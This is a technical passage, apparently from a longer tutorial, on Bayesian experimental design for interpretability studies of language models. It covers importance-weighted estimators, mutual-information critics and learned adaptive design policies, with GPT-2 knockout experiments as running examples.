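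A simple average of these estimates would give early sentences too much weight. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) corrects this. It multiplies each effect by

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

and averages the results, where M is the total number of runs. If the method picks at random, every weight is 1. If the first of 100 picks from a pool of 1,000 was five times as likely as under random selection, its weight is 0.28. Picking at random in 10% of cases also keeps every weight at or below 10.

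Farquhar and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with about 80,000 parameters. The unweighted average overestimated the classifier's error because the method had picked hard images. The weights removed this bias and reduced the variance. In a test with linear regression, the weights also removed the bias, but the estimates varied a lot because the selection rule was poor.

The ideal rule samples each input in proportion to its effect. In the pool of 1,000, this means picking only affected sentences, each with probability 0.01, and a single run gives 1/(0.01 × 1,000) = 0.1, which is exactly right. Following this rule requires already knowing the effects, so in practice one needs a way to guess them that takes little compute.

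### Does choosing inputs save runs?

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) used LURE to estimate a model's average error when labels for the test data are expensive. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the labels, and the method samples inputs in proportion to their predicted error. With image classifiers, it needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which is harder. But when they trained a network on only 250 images and used its own uncertainty to guide the sampling, the estimates were worse than with random sampling.

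*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to text classification by models with up to 70 billion parameters. The method reduced error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. The paper also estimated the uncertainty from a single run, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

The weights have performed less well in later work. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their answers and found that LURE did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to inputs that are easy for the surrogate but hard for the tested model. Such inputs are unlikely to be selected, so when one is, its large weight dominates the estimate.

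For example, suppose that in the pool of 1,000 the method misclassifies ten affected sentences as unaffected and ten unaffected ones as affected, then draws 50 from each group. About 56% of the time, the sample contains none of the ten misclassified affected sentences, and the estimate is about 0.09. Each one that is drawn adds 0.018 to the estimate. The standard error is 0.013, still less than half the 0.028 for 100 random sentences, but about 95% of the variance comes from how many of those ten are drawn.

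Liu and colleagues sort inputs into groups by the surrogate's uncertainty and sample at random within each group, taking more from groups where they expect more varied results. With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling.

Another option is to use the cheap guess in the estimate itself, as Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) do in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*. In its simplest form, their estimate is

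(average guess over the whole pool) + (weighted average of exact result − guess over the runs)

A biased guess does not bias the estimate, because the exact runs measure the guess's average error and the second term removes it. On two image datasets, random sampling beat LURE, and the new method did at least as well as random sampling. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals become accurate as the number of runs grows if, among other conditions, every remaining input always has at least some minimum chance of being selected.

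All these studies aim to use fewer labels, whereas an interpretability researcher wants to use fewer forward passes. The formulas still apply, since they require only a fixed number for each input, and a knockout's effect on an input is such a number. Edge attribution patching (EAP) could supply the guesses with little compute, and exact patching on a random sample of sentences would correct its average error b(e). If EAP's scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the exact effects, the best-scaled version of the estimate would have 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 times the variance, so about a fifth as many exact runs would give the same precision. This saving is extrapolated from the studies of labeling, and the correlation of 0.9 is made up for illustration.

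The closest test on network internals is *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), in which crowd workers checked explanations, such as "lizard", of single neurons in image classifiers. Most earlier studies showed workers only the images that activate a neuron most, which can't reveal whether the neuron stays inactive for other lizards. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a good explanation should describe both the inputs that activate a neuron and those that don't. Checking this requires all kinds of images, but a small random sample might contain no lizards.

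Oikarinen and colleagues therefore sampled more heavily from images that activated the neuron strongly and that a low-compute image model labelled as lizards, then used weights to correct for the uneven sampling. They needed about 30 times fewer labels than with random sampling, probably because the concepts were rare and the image model could detect them. A similar reduction might be possible for a knockout that matters on only a few recognizable sentences.

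### It depends what the inputs are for

Weights are needed to estimate a population effect, but not to describe one input exactly. One run can establish that removing a head lowers the logit difference by 1.2 on a particular sentence, regardless of why that sentence was chosen. One run can also refute a claim about every sentence, but it can't show how common the exceptions are.

Unusual inputs are often best for telling hypotheses apart. Suppose two hypotheses each predict exactly which sentences a knockout affects, and they disagree about only 40 of the 1,000. A random sample of 50 has about a one in eight chance of missing all 40, while one sentence chosen from the 40 is enough to decide. Bayes' rule needs no weights to correct for this choice, since it uses only the probability that each hypothesis gives to the outcome on that sentence. Farquhar and colleagues mention that the physicist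 David MacKay dismissed concerns about selection bias on similar grounds, but they object that his argument assumes a correct model.

If both hypotheses are simplifications, the choice of sentences can decide which one fits better. Suppose hypothesis A is off by 0.1 on the 900 ordinary sentences and by 0.8 on the 100 unusual ones, while hypothesis B is off by 0.3 on all of them. Over the whole pool, A has the lower mean squared error, 0.073 against 0.09. On a sample of 50 ordinary and 50 unusual sentences, A's error rises to 0.325 while B's stays at 0.09, so B looks much better.

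In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) analyze this problem and point out that the EIG has no term for how representative the data are. In their experiments, adding that term and one for whether the data would counteract the model's errors worked better than seeking information alone. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) reports that assuming more variation in the observations also reduces the bias. For a deterministic network, that would mean a wider discrepancy term.

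A researcher who wants the hypothesis that best predicts typical sentences can also change the score. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* proposes the expected predictive information gain,

EPIG(x) = E[I(y; y*|x, x*)]

where x* is a random input from the population and y* is its outcome. The score measures how much running x would reveal about a typical input. With the ordinary score, larger pools led to worse predictions, because they contained more obscure inputs for the method to pick. The conflict exists in the other direction too. When Kossen and colleagues sampled by mutual information to estimate an average error, the result was worse than sampling by how uncertain the model's prediction was.

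### Running the whole pool

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to run every input in the pool. All the LURE weights are then 1, and the average effect over the pool is exact. At a hundred passes a second, running 1,000 sentences both with and without a knockout takes twenty seconds, so there's little point in selecting sentences for a single knockout. Selection matters when there are many interventions, such as scoring every edge of GPT-2 small. Exact scores on 1,000 sentences, at two passes per edge per sentence, would take about 65 million passes, or seven and a half days.

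Even an exact average over the pool is only an estimate for a wider set of sentences. If the 1,000 sentences were sampled at random from the templates, the average of 0.1 estimates the average over all the sentences the templates can generate, with a standard error of 0.3/√1,000, or about 0.009. If somebody wrote the sentences by hand, no formula gives a standard error for sentences in general.

### Leaving the inputs random on purpose

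An experimenter can also choose only the intervention and draw the sentences at random. The outcome of this design is a distribution of effects, and p(y|θ,ξ) is the fraction of sentences on which hypothesis θ predicts the effect y. Engineers similarly distinguish a design from the conditions in which it has to work. *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures under Input Uncertainty* (2025) separates problems where the experimenter can set the conditions during the search from those where the conditions stay random. With a neural network, the experimenter can always choose whether to set the input or leave it random.

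It's worth keeping the whole distribution and not just its average. A knockout with an effect of 1 on 10% of sentences has the same average as one with an effect of 0.1 on every sentence. Comparing averages will never tell the two apart, but a single run will. (A neural critic can compare whole distributions.)

Random inputs provide less information than chosen ones when the hypotheses make a prediction for each sentence. In the example where two equally likely hypotheses disagree about 40 sentences, testing one of those 40 provides one bit, while testing a random sentence provides 0.04 bits on average. Random inputs make more sense when the hypotheses predict only how often an effect occurs, or when the same runs must also be used to estimate a population effect.

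### More interventions or more inputs?

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 runs and wants the average effect of removing three heads at random from a circuit of 26, which has 2,600 such sets. With K sets and n fresh random sentences for each, the variance of the estimate is approximately

τ²/K + σ²/(Kn)

where τ is the standard deviation of the population effects across sets and σ is the standard deviation across sentences for a given set. The total Kn is fixed at 1,000, so only the first term can change, and it's smallest with one sentence per set. If τ and σ are both 1, 1,000 sets with one sentence each give a standard error of 0.045, compared with 0.145 for 50 sets with 20 sentences each.

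This changes if switching interventions is expensive. *Robust Bayesian Target Value Optimization* (2023) gives the example of a manufacturing chain, where adjusting the design can cost far more than repeating a run. If each new intervention takes c₀ units of compute and each run takes c₁, the best number of sentences per intervention is (σ/τ)√(c₀/c₁). Removing a different set of heads usually takes almost no extra compute, which favours more interventions.

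Testing each intervention on only one sentence gives little information about any particular intervention, though. To estimate each effect separately, the researcher should give each intervention a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of its effect (σ). This is Neyman allocation, which Liu and colleagues approximate for groups of inputs. With 100 runs and two knockouts whose effects have standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.1, the variances of the two estimates add up to 0.010 under a 90–10 split, compared with 0.0164 under an even split. The standard deviations are unknown at the start, so the researcher has to use some runs to estimate them.

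Ranking interventions can take many more runs. The two edges with population effects of 1.00 and 0.97 would each have to be tested on about 2,200 sentences for the gap between their effects to equal two standard errors. If both edges were tested on the same sentences and their effects had a correlation of 0.9, about 220 sentences would be enough. Clearly strong or clearly weak edges need far fewer, so it makes sense to concentrate on the edges that are hard to rank. *Bayesian Optimization with Expensive Integrands* (Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier, 2018) presents a method for the related problem of finding the design with the best average performance. The method chooses the next design and the next condition together.

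Picking the intervention with the largest estimated effect introduces a separate selection bias. If 100 interventions all have a true effect of 1 and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05, the largest estimate will be about 1.13 on average. Weighting the inputs doesn't correct this, because the bias comes from choosing among interventions. The researcher should re-estimate the chosen intervention's effect on sentences that weren't used to choose it.

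## How can a neural critic score an experiment without a likelihood?

Suppose an experimenter removes a head, draws 20 sentences at random and records the 20 logit differences. Every forward pass is exact, and for any given sentences a hypothesis θ predicts 20 definite numbers. But to score the design before drawing the sentences, the experimenter has to know p(y|θ,ξ), the probability of each possible set of results. Even for a single sentence this is an average,

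p(y|θ,ξ) = E[π(y − g(θ,x,ξ))]

taken over every sentence x that the templates can produce, where π is the probability density of the discrepancy. Averages like this rarely have a formula. If π is something simple like a bell curve, a few thousand sentences give a good estimate. With 20 sentences whose discrepancies are correlated the calculation is much harder, and if the experimenter describes the discrepancy by a file of residuals from held-out interventions, π has no formula either. (An analysis that keeps track of which sentence gave which result has to average only over the discrepancy, which is often easier.)

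Drawing a possible outcome still requires no formula, as when the runnable circuit served as the simulator. The only new step is adding the residuals from a randomly chosen held-out knockout to the predictions.

### Turning draws into a score

*Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models by Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Kleinegesse and Gutmann, 2020) shows how to choose a design using only samples from a simulator. Kleinegesse and Gutmann developed the method for sciences like epidemiology and pharmacology. It would apply to a neural network as follows.

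1. Draw a large set of hypotheses from the prior.
2. For each hypothesis, draw sentences from the templates.
3. Compute the outcome that the hypothesis predicts for those sentences under the current design.
4. Add a draw from the discrepancy distribution. This gives one simulated outcome, matched with the hypothesis that produced it.
5. Shuffle the outcomes among the hypotheses to get mismatched pairs.
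6. Give both kinds of pair to the critic, a small auxiliary network, and adjust its weights so that it scores matched pairs high and mismatched pairs low.
7. Calculate a lower bound on the mutual information from the scores, and change the design slightly in the direction that raises the bound.
8. Go back to step 2, and stop when the bound no longer rises.

The method improves the critic and the design together, so it spends little computation on scoring bad designs accurately. The experimenter runs the real experiment on the network only after choosing a design.

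Training can require many simulations, however. For a straight-line model with one measurement, Kleinegesse and Gutmann used 30,000 hypotheses, simulated new outcomes for all of them in every round of training, and needed about 15,000 rounds. Those 450 million simulated outcomes are manageable when the simulator is one line of algebra. If each hypothesis were a runnable circuit in GPT-2 small and each outcome took one forward pass, simulating that many would take 52 days at a hundred passes a second. A network study would have to store and reuse predictions, or use hypotheses that predict outcomes without running anything.

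### What the critic learns

The critic takes a hypothesis and an outcome and returns one number, T(θ,y). Two closely related formulas turn these numbers into a lower bound on the mutual information I. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is

I ≥ E_matched[T(θ,y)] − ln E_shuffled[exp T(θ,y)]

and the NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, is

I ≥ E_matched[T(θ,y)] − (1/e) E_shuffled[exp T(θ,y)]

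The subscripts indicate which pairs to average over. The results are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Both bounds hold for any critic, however badly trained, provided the averages are exact. Kleinegesse and Gutmann used NWJ, which equals the true mutual information when

T(θ,y) = 1 + ln[p(θ|y,ξ) / p(θ)]

We can check the bound on the knockout example from the beginning, where the two hypotheses had prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A critic that returns 1 for every pair gives a bound of 1 − (1/e)e = 0. The ideal critic gives 0.146 nats, or 0.21 bits, which matches the expected information gain (EIG) from the direct calculation. A half-trained critic with scores midway between those of the other two gives 0.16 bits.

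The trained critic also supplies the posterior, because rearranging the formula for the ideal T gives

p(θ|y,ξ) = p(θ) exp(T(θ,y) − 1)

For the stand-in hypothesis and a small fall, the ideal critic returns 2.32, so the posterior is 0.2 × e^1.32, or 0.75, as before. After the real experiment, the researcher puts the observed outcome into the critic and calculates each hypothesis's probability in the same way. But if the outcome is unlike anything the hypotheses produced in simulation, the critic is extrapolating and the probabilities may be meaningless. As a partial check, the researcher can add up the probabilities before any rescaling. With a well-trained NWJ critic, the sum should be close to 1.

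Kleinegesse and Gutmann (2021), in *Gradient-based Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models using Mutual Information Lower Bounds*, extended the method to other training objectives and other goals, such as predicting a future measurement. One of the objectives is InfoNCE, which works like a matching test. It takes a batch of K matched pairs, and for each outcome the critic has to pick out the hypothesis that produced it from all K in the batch:

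I ≥ E[(1/K) Σᵢ ln( exp T(θᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp T(θⱼ,yᵢ)) )]

The best critic T here is the log likelihood plus an unknown term that depends only on the outcome. For a given outcome, this term is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by exp T and normalize to get the posterior.

The other objective, JSD (for Jensen–Shannon divergence), trains the critic to classify pairs as matched or shuffled. The loss is ln(1 + e^−T) for each matched pair and ln(1 + e^T) for each shuffled one. The critic that minimizes this loss is the log ratio of posterior to prior. The objective itself doesn't estimate mutual information, but one can get an estimate by adding 1 to the trained critic and putting it into the NWJ formula.

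An older method, likelihood-free inference by ratio estimation (LFIRE), learns the same ratio with logistic regression. *Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models via Mutual Information* (Kleinegesse, Drovandi and Gutmann, 2020) used it to choose experiments one at a time. For a given θ, LFIRE simulates outcomes under θ and under hypotheses drawn at random, then fits a regression that tells the two sets apart from a few summaries, such as the outcome, its square and its cube. The fitted log odds estimate ln[p(y|θ,ξ)/p(y|ξ)]. Averaging the log odds over simulated pairs gives the mutual information, and multiplying the prior by the ratio gives the posterior. In one test, the unknown was a wave's frequency and the design was when to measure the wave. After four measurements, the estimate was 0.503 (95% interval 0.481 to 0.527), and the true value was 0.5. LFIRE fits a separate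 regression for every θ, whereas a single critic covers them all. Kleinegesse and Gutmann showed that JSD's objective is otherwise the same as LFIRE's, averaged over θ.

### How well it worked in simulations

Kleinegesse and Gutmann compared the three objectives on toy models in which a measurement depends on a setting d through a straight line, a logarithm or a square root. Each model had two unknown parameters, and the noise was the sum of a normally distributed term and a skewed one. The experimenter could take ten measurements with d between −2 and 2. When the goal was to estimate the line's parameters, all three objectives placed the measurements at the two ends of the range. When the goal was to identify the correct model, they also placed some near zero, where only the logarithm drops steeply.

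The table shows how much information the chosen designs provided about the model alone and about the model and its parameters jointly. The last column gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the critic's posterior and a reference posterior for the joint task.

| Training objective | Model (nats) | Model and parameters (nats) | Error of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWJ | 0.726 | 3.72 | 0.728 |
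| InfoNCE | 0.725 | 3.80 | 0.053 |
| JSD | 0.730 | 3.95 | 0.026 |
| Reference value | 0.737 | 3.97 | |

On the joint task, NWJ's information score was only 6% below the reference, but its posterior was 28 times as far off as JSD's. Kleinegesse and Gutmann attribute the posterior error partly to poor estimates of the logarithmic model's parameters. Even an experimenter who trusts a critic to rank designs should therefore check its posterior separately, for instance by simulating outcomes from known hypotheses and seeing how often the posterior recovers them.

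The larger test simulated an epidemic among 500 people, two of whom were infectious at the start. People become infectious as soon as they are infected in one model, while the other includes a delay. Both models are stochastic differential equations, which describe continuous change with random disturbances, and the experimenter sees only noisy counts of infectious people. The design specified up to ten times at which to count them. When the goal was to tell the models apart, the times selected using the critic fell between 15 and 40 on a scale of 0 to 100. With ten counts, the critic identified the right model almost every time. The F1 score, which is 1 when every classification is right, was 0.996 for the model without a delay and 0.983 for the model with one.

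It did less well at estimating the rates. In the model without a delay, the most probable infection rate averaged 0.59, close to the true value of 0.60. But the most probable recovery rate averaged 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.01, while the true value was 0.15. Kleinegesse and Gutmann say the average posterior captures the true values well. That seems too favorable a description for the recovery rate, unless the 0.07 is a misprint.

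Their earlier paper has a more instructive problem. When they asked for 100 measurements of a straight line with d between −10 and 10, the method put most of them around the middle. They calculated the information from this layout as 5.78 nats, compared with 4.61 for a layout with all the measurements at the two ends, and concluded that with so many measurements it's better to stay near zero. But 4.61 can't be right. The prior variance of each parameter was 9, and so was the variance of the noise. If the noise followed a bell curve, 50 measurements at each end would provide

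½ ln(1 + 100) + ½ ln(1 + 10,000) = 6.9 nats

and when the prior is a bell curve, no other noise with the same variance leaves less information than that. So the ends are almost certainly the better place to measure, as one would expect for a straight line. The method had probably stopped at a local optimum, and the reference calculation meant to catch this had failed. It isn't clear why it failed. Anyone using a critic on a new problem would do well to include a case whose answer is known from a formula.

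For a drug study with ten blood samples, the method also chose early, middle and late sampling times similar to those an earlier, independent study had found by other means. All these experiments were simulations of physical or biological systems, not neural networks.

### When outcomes are nearly exact

Mutual information grows without limit as noise shrinks, and large values are hard to estimate with a critic. The InfoNCE bound can't exceed log K, where K is the number of hypotheses in the batch. The fraction inside its logarithm divides the right hypothesis's score by the average score of all K hypotheses. That average includes the right hypothesis, so even if the critic scores the wrong ones near zero, the average is at least 1/K of the right one's score and the fraction is at most K. The limit is about 10 bits for a batch of 1,000 pairs and 6 bits for a batch of 64.

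The ceiling makes good designs hard to tell apart. Suppose the predictions for one knockout have a standard deviation of 1, those for another have a standard deviation of 2, and the noise is 0.0001. The true values are 13.3 and 14.3 bits, so the second knockout is better by one bit. With batches of 1,000, even a perfect critic would give them about 9.8 and 9.9. An imperfect critic could easily reverse the order, and a gradient-based method would have almost no gradient to follow. Enlarging the batch raises the ceiling slowly, because each extra bit requires twice as many pairs and the critic has to score every hypothesis in the batch against every outcome. A ceiling of 20 bits requires a batch of about a million pairs, and therefore about a trillion scores.

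The NWJ and Donsker–Varadhan bounds have no such ceiling, but their estimates become erratic. Suppose 2²⁰ (about a million) hypotheses each predict a different outcome, so that one measurement provides 20 bits. A shuffled pair then has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident. The ideal critic's exp(T − 1) is about a million for those accidental matches and zero for all other shuffled pairs, so its true average is 1. A batch of 1,000 shuffled pairs almost always contains no accidental match, which makes the estimated average 0 and the NWJ estimate one nat too high. About one batch in a thousand does contain a match, and its NWJ estimate falls below −1,000 nats. Training makes this worse, because in a batch with no accidental matches the critic can raise its scores for matched pairs without any penalty.

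*Learning Channel Capacity with Neural Mutual Information Estimator* (2023) cites theoretical work showing that the variance of NWJ and of MINE, a popular estimator based on Donsker–Varadhan, grows exponentially with the true mutual information. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) tested estimators on data whose mutual information was known. On Gaussian data with 2 bits of mutual information, all seven estimators had a mean squared error between 0.11 and 0.15. At 10 bits, the mean squared error was 18.4 for InfoNCE (a typical error of 4.3 bits), 8.9 for NWJ, and about ten million for plain Donsker–Varadhan. It stayed below 1.7 for SMILE, which limits the size of the exponential terms, but NWJ and MINE were more accurate than SMILE on images with high mutual information.

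Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with the choice of formula. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that takes N samples and returns a number which, whatever distribution the samples came from, is at least 99% certain not to exceed the true mutual information. They proved that with at least 50 samples, such a method will return at most

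2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. The reason is similar to the birthday problem. If a variable takes many more than N² equally likely values, N samples will probably all be different. They would also all be different if it took a billion times as many values, so the samples can't show how large its entropy is beyond roughly ln N², and a variable can't share more information than it has. McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in the original paper on MINE, which had claimed that a modest number of samples was enough.

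For 1,000 samples the limit is 27 bits, enough to distinguish more than 100 million hypotheses, so InfoNCE's ceiling and the variance of the other bounds will usually cause problems first. The theorem also applies only to guarantees that assume nothing about the distribution, and an experimenter who wrote the prior and the simulator knows a good deal about it. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the two entropies in the formula for mutual information separately, which gives up the guarantee but can produce sensible estimates of large values.

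A better remedy is to avoid large values. If σ matches the size of the discrepancy, most experiments will be worth a few bits, like the earlier knockout worth 2.35 bits. All the estimators work reasonably well in that range, though a mean squared error of 0.12 is still a typical error of about a third of a bit. That is accurate enough to tell a good knockout from a useless one, but not to choose between one worth 1.58 bits and one worth 1.55. Scoring both designs on the same simulated hypotheses, sentences and discrepancies should help, because the scores will then share some of their error, and the shared part cancels in the difference between them.

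### Designs without a gradient

Step 7 changes the design slightly in the direction that raises the bound. Kleinegesse and Gutmann find this direction by treating each simulated outcome as a fixed function of the design once the random draws are made. They then use the chain rule to multiply the rate at which the critic's score changes with the outcome by the rate at which the outcome changes with the design.

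This works for a measurement time, which is continuous. It also works for some interventions on a network, such as multiplying a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 or adding a vector of any length to the residual stream. The gradient exists in these cases if the hypothesis makes a prediction for each value. Step 7 isn't possible for discrete choices, such as using the word "Mary" or "John", or removing head 3 or head 4, because there are no values in between.

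When there are only a few designs, one can train a critic for each and keep the design with the highest score. If training a critic takes a minute, scoring all 2,600 sets of three heads from the 26-head circuit would take 43 hours, and scoring all 67 million subsets of the circuit would take 128 years.

Bayesian optimization tries fewer designs. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and uses it to decide which design to score next. Kleinegesse and Gutmann used it to choose where to measure gas from a leak, since their fluid simulator had no gradients, and retrained the critic at every location they tried. Kleinegesse and colleagues used it with LFIRE on a problem with discrete designs. Their simulation of cells closing a wound produced 145 images, and they wanted to know which ones a technician should count to estimate how fast the cells move and multiply. The method selected late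 images, which are good for estimating how fast cells multiply, four times in a row, and then image 2, which is better for estimating movement. An ordinary Gaussian process tended to overfit the discrete designs, so they used a more elaborate version. Because their simulator was also slow, they used only 300 hypotheses. The final 95% interval for the probability that a cell moves was wide, from 0.17 to 0.64, around a true value of 0.35.

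Images in a sequence have an order, so image 80 is likely to be about as informative as image 81, but the numbering of attention heads doesn't indicate similarity. Bayesian optimization on sets of heads would need another measure of similarity, perhaps how many heads two sets share. Even then, removing one more head could make the score jump because of a backup head. Kleinegesse and Gutmann also list random search and evolutionary algorithms as options, and warn that methods without gradients scale poorly as designs get more complicated.

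Another approach is to make the problem continuous. In the epidemic study, the standard simulation moves whole people between groups, so its outcomes change in jumps. Kleinegesse and Gutmann replaced it with equations that allow fractions of a person. For a network, one could give each head a continuous setting from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact), optimize the settings using the gradient, and round them at the end. Kleinegesse and Gutmann mention relaxing discrete variables in this way but leave it for future work. However, a hypothesis about which heads are necessary may not predict anything about a half-removed head, and if the best settings are all 0.5, rounding them may not produce anything close to a good experiment.

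One could also train a single critic that receives the design as a third input. Kleinegesse and Gutmann suggest this as a way to make training faster and more robust. For discrete designs it would have the further advantage that scoring a new set of heads requires no retraining. However, the critic is unlikely to be equally good at every design. Each score is a lower bound, and where the critic is poor the bound is loose, so an excellent experiment can rank low just because the critic has seen few like it. Before running anything on the network, it would be sensible to retrain a separate critic on each of the leading candidates. (The next step, training a network to propose the designs as well, also relies on bounds of this kind.)

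### When counting is better

Many network studies don't need a critic. Suppose there are eight hypotheses, each with a definite prediction for every sentence, and a discrepancy that follows a bell curve. For a given knockout, the researcher can calculate and store all the predictions on 1,000 sentences. If the hypotheses are runnable circuits, this takes 8,000 forward passes, or 80 seconds at a hundred passes a second. Averaging the bell curve over the stored predictions gives the likelihood of any outcome under each hypothesis. The researcher then simulates 10,000 outcomes, applies Bayes' rule to each, and averages the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior probability for the hypothesis that produced it. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 bit, the average has a standard error of 0.01 bits, which is far below the typical error of the critics in the benchmark, and the method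 avoids the risk of failed training.

When the outcome has only a few possible values, one can estimate the EIG by counting simulated outcomes, without even a bell curve. In the knockout example, one could simulate 1,000 outcomes under each hypothesis and count how many show a small fall. At the assumed probabilities of 0.05 and 0.6, the expected counts are 50 and 600, and the estimated EIG has a standard error of about 0.014 bits.

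Counting fails when the outcome has many parts. Twenty logit differences, each sorted into ten bins, have 10²⁰ possible combinations, and no simulation will visit the same one twice. If the discrepancy comes from stored residuals, there's no density to calculate either. But with a finite list of hypotheses, an ordinary classifier may still be a better choice than a critic trained on shuffled pairs. It takes the outcome and returns a probability for each hypothesis. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right hypothesis, can't on average be less than the uncertainty that really remains, so

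EIG(ξ) ≥ H(θ) − cross-entropy

With eight equally likely hypotheses, the prior entropy H(θ) is 3 bits, so if the critic's cross-entropy on fresh simulations is 1.2 bits, the experiment is worth at least 1.8 bits. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies, but here the prior gives one exactly and only the other has to be estimated. The only limit on the score is H(θ), which is also the most information any experiment could provide, and rare accidental matches can't distort the average.

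That leaves critics for problems where the hypotheses have continuous parameters or are too numerous to list, and where the outcome has many parts and no usable density. An example would be a hypothesis that gives each of 26 heads its own strength, tested on the logit differences of 20 random sentences, where the discrepancies are correlated.

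## How does a learned design policy choose the next experiment?

Bisection is a simple design policy. To find the layer of GPT-2 small where the right name reaches the end of the sentence, an experimenter can first copy the residual stream after layer 6. If this restores the right answer, the next copy goes after layer 3, and otherwise after layer 9. The results so far determine the next design, so nobody has to calculate an expected information gain (EIG) between runs. But for most sets of hypotheses, nobody knows a rule this good. In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to serve as the policy.

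### Scoring a whole campaign

Their method, DAD, trains the policy on simulated campaigns of T experiments each:

1. Draw a hypothesis θ₀ from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Give the policy the record so far, which is empty at the start, and take the design it returns.
3. Simulate an outcome of that design under θ₀, and add the design and outcome to the record.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the record contains T experiments.
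5. Score the finished record, adjust the policy's weights to raise the score, and start again with a new θ₀.

The score should measure the total information from the campaign. Each experiment reduces the entropy of the hypotheses by some expected amount. When we add up these reductions, every intermediate entropy cancels, which leaves only the entropy before the campaign minus the expected entropy after it. In terms of outcomes, the total is

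I(π) = E[log p(h|θ₀,π) − log p(h|π)]

where π is the policy and h is the finished record. So training never requires a posterior in the middle of a campaign. It also rewards an experiment that reveals little by itself but makes later experiments more informative.

The first term is easy to calculate, because p(h|θ₀,π) is the product of the T likelihoods. The second, p(h|π), is the probability of the record averaged over all hypotheses, and it usually has no formula. DAD estimates it by drawing L more hypotheses from the prior, known as contrastive hypotheses, and calculating how probable each of them makes the same record. The result is the sequential prior contrastive estimation bound, or sPCE:

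sPCE(π,L) = E[ log ( p(h|θ₀,π) / ((1/(L+1)) Σ p(h|θₗ,π)) ) ]

The sum runs over all L + 1 hypotheses, including θ₀. The score is high if the record is much more probable under the truth than under a typical alternative. On average, the score never exceeds the true total, and under mild conditions the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/L. But because the denominator's average includes θ₀, the score can't exceed log(L + 1), the same kind of limit that InfoNCE has. Leaving θ₀ out of the denominator gives an upper bound instead. Foster and colleagues use this bound to check their results but not for training, because it can become arbitrarily large.

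The policy itself consists of two small networks. An encoder E turns each pair of design and outcome into a list of numbers. The policy adds up these lists, and a second network F turns the sum into the next design:

next design = F(E(ξ₁,y₁) + … + E(ξₜ,yₜ))

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so neither does the next design. Foster and colleagues prove that the best policy has this property if the outcomes are independent once the hypothesis is known, since the posterior is then the same for any ordering of the record. Order shouldn't matter for a trained network either, because running it doesn't change it. (Duplicates are a small problem. Repeating an exact experiment adds nothing to what the experimenter knows, but it does change the sum, so the policy has to learn to disregard it.)

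### Results in simulations

The largest test was to locate two hidden sources in a plane. Each source emits a signal that weakens with the square of the distance, and the experimenter measures the total signal at 30 points of their choice. The trained policy measured along a spiral until it detected a strong signal, then took several measurements close together. The lower and upper bounds on its information gain were 10.9 and 12.4 nats. The best fixed set of 30 points gained about 8.9 nats, and random points gained 8.3. A conventional method that updated its posterior and searched for a new design after every measurement also gained about 8.9 nats, but it took two and a half hours to choose the 30 points, compared with 0.05 seconds for the policy.

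Another test had binary outcomes, as a simple knockout does. A simulated person answered 20 questions of the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?", to measure how strongly the person discounts the future. DAD gained 5.0 nats (7.2 bits) of information. An adaptive method built for this kind of question gained 4.5 nats, and a fixed list of questions optimized in advance gained 2.5. In a third test, on when to count infections in an epidemic, the differences were slight. DAD gained 2.11 nats, the conventional adaptive method 2.08 and a fixed schedule 2.02.

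A policy trained in advance can beat the conventional method, which does a fresh calculation at each step. One reason, according to Foster and colleagues, is that the conventional method has to approximate the posterior, and a poor approximation leads to poor designs. This problem matters less for a network study with a short list of hypotheses, where one can calculate the posterior exactly.

The other reason is that the conventional method looks only one step ahead. Foster and colleagues isolated this effect in a problem with one source on a line and two measurements, where the best single step can be calculated exactly. That step is to measure in the middle, at 0, but the source is then equally likely to be on either side, and the second measurement can search only one side. DAD learned to measure at about −0.4 first and then search to the right of that point, and it gained more information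 in total than the exact one-step method.

### The score when answers are exact

Suppose the readout is discrete and every hypothesis makes a definite prediction. The likelihood of an outcome is then 1 if the hypothesis predicted it and 0 if it didn't. The likelihood of a whole record is a product of these, so it is 1 for a hypothesis that predicted every outcome and 0 for all others. The true hypothesis θ₀ always has a likelihood of 1. Let S be the number of survivors, meaning hypotheses among the L + 1 that predicted every outcome, including θ₀. The average in the denominator is S/(L + 1), so the score of the record is

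log((L + 1)/S)

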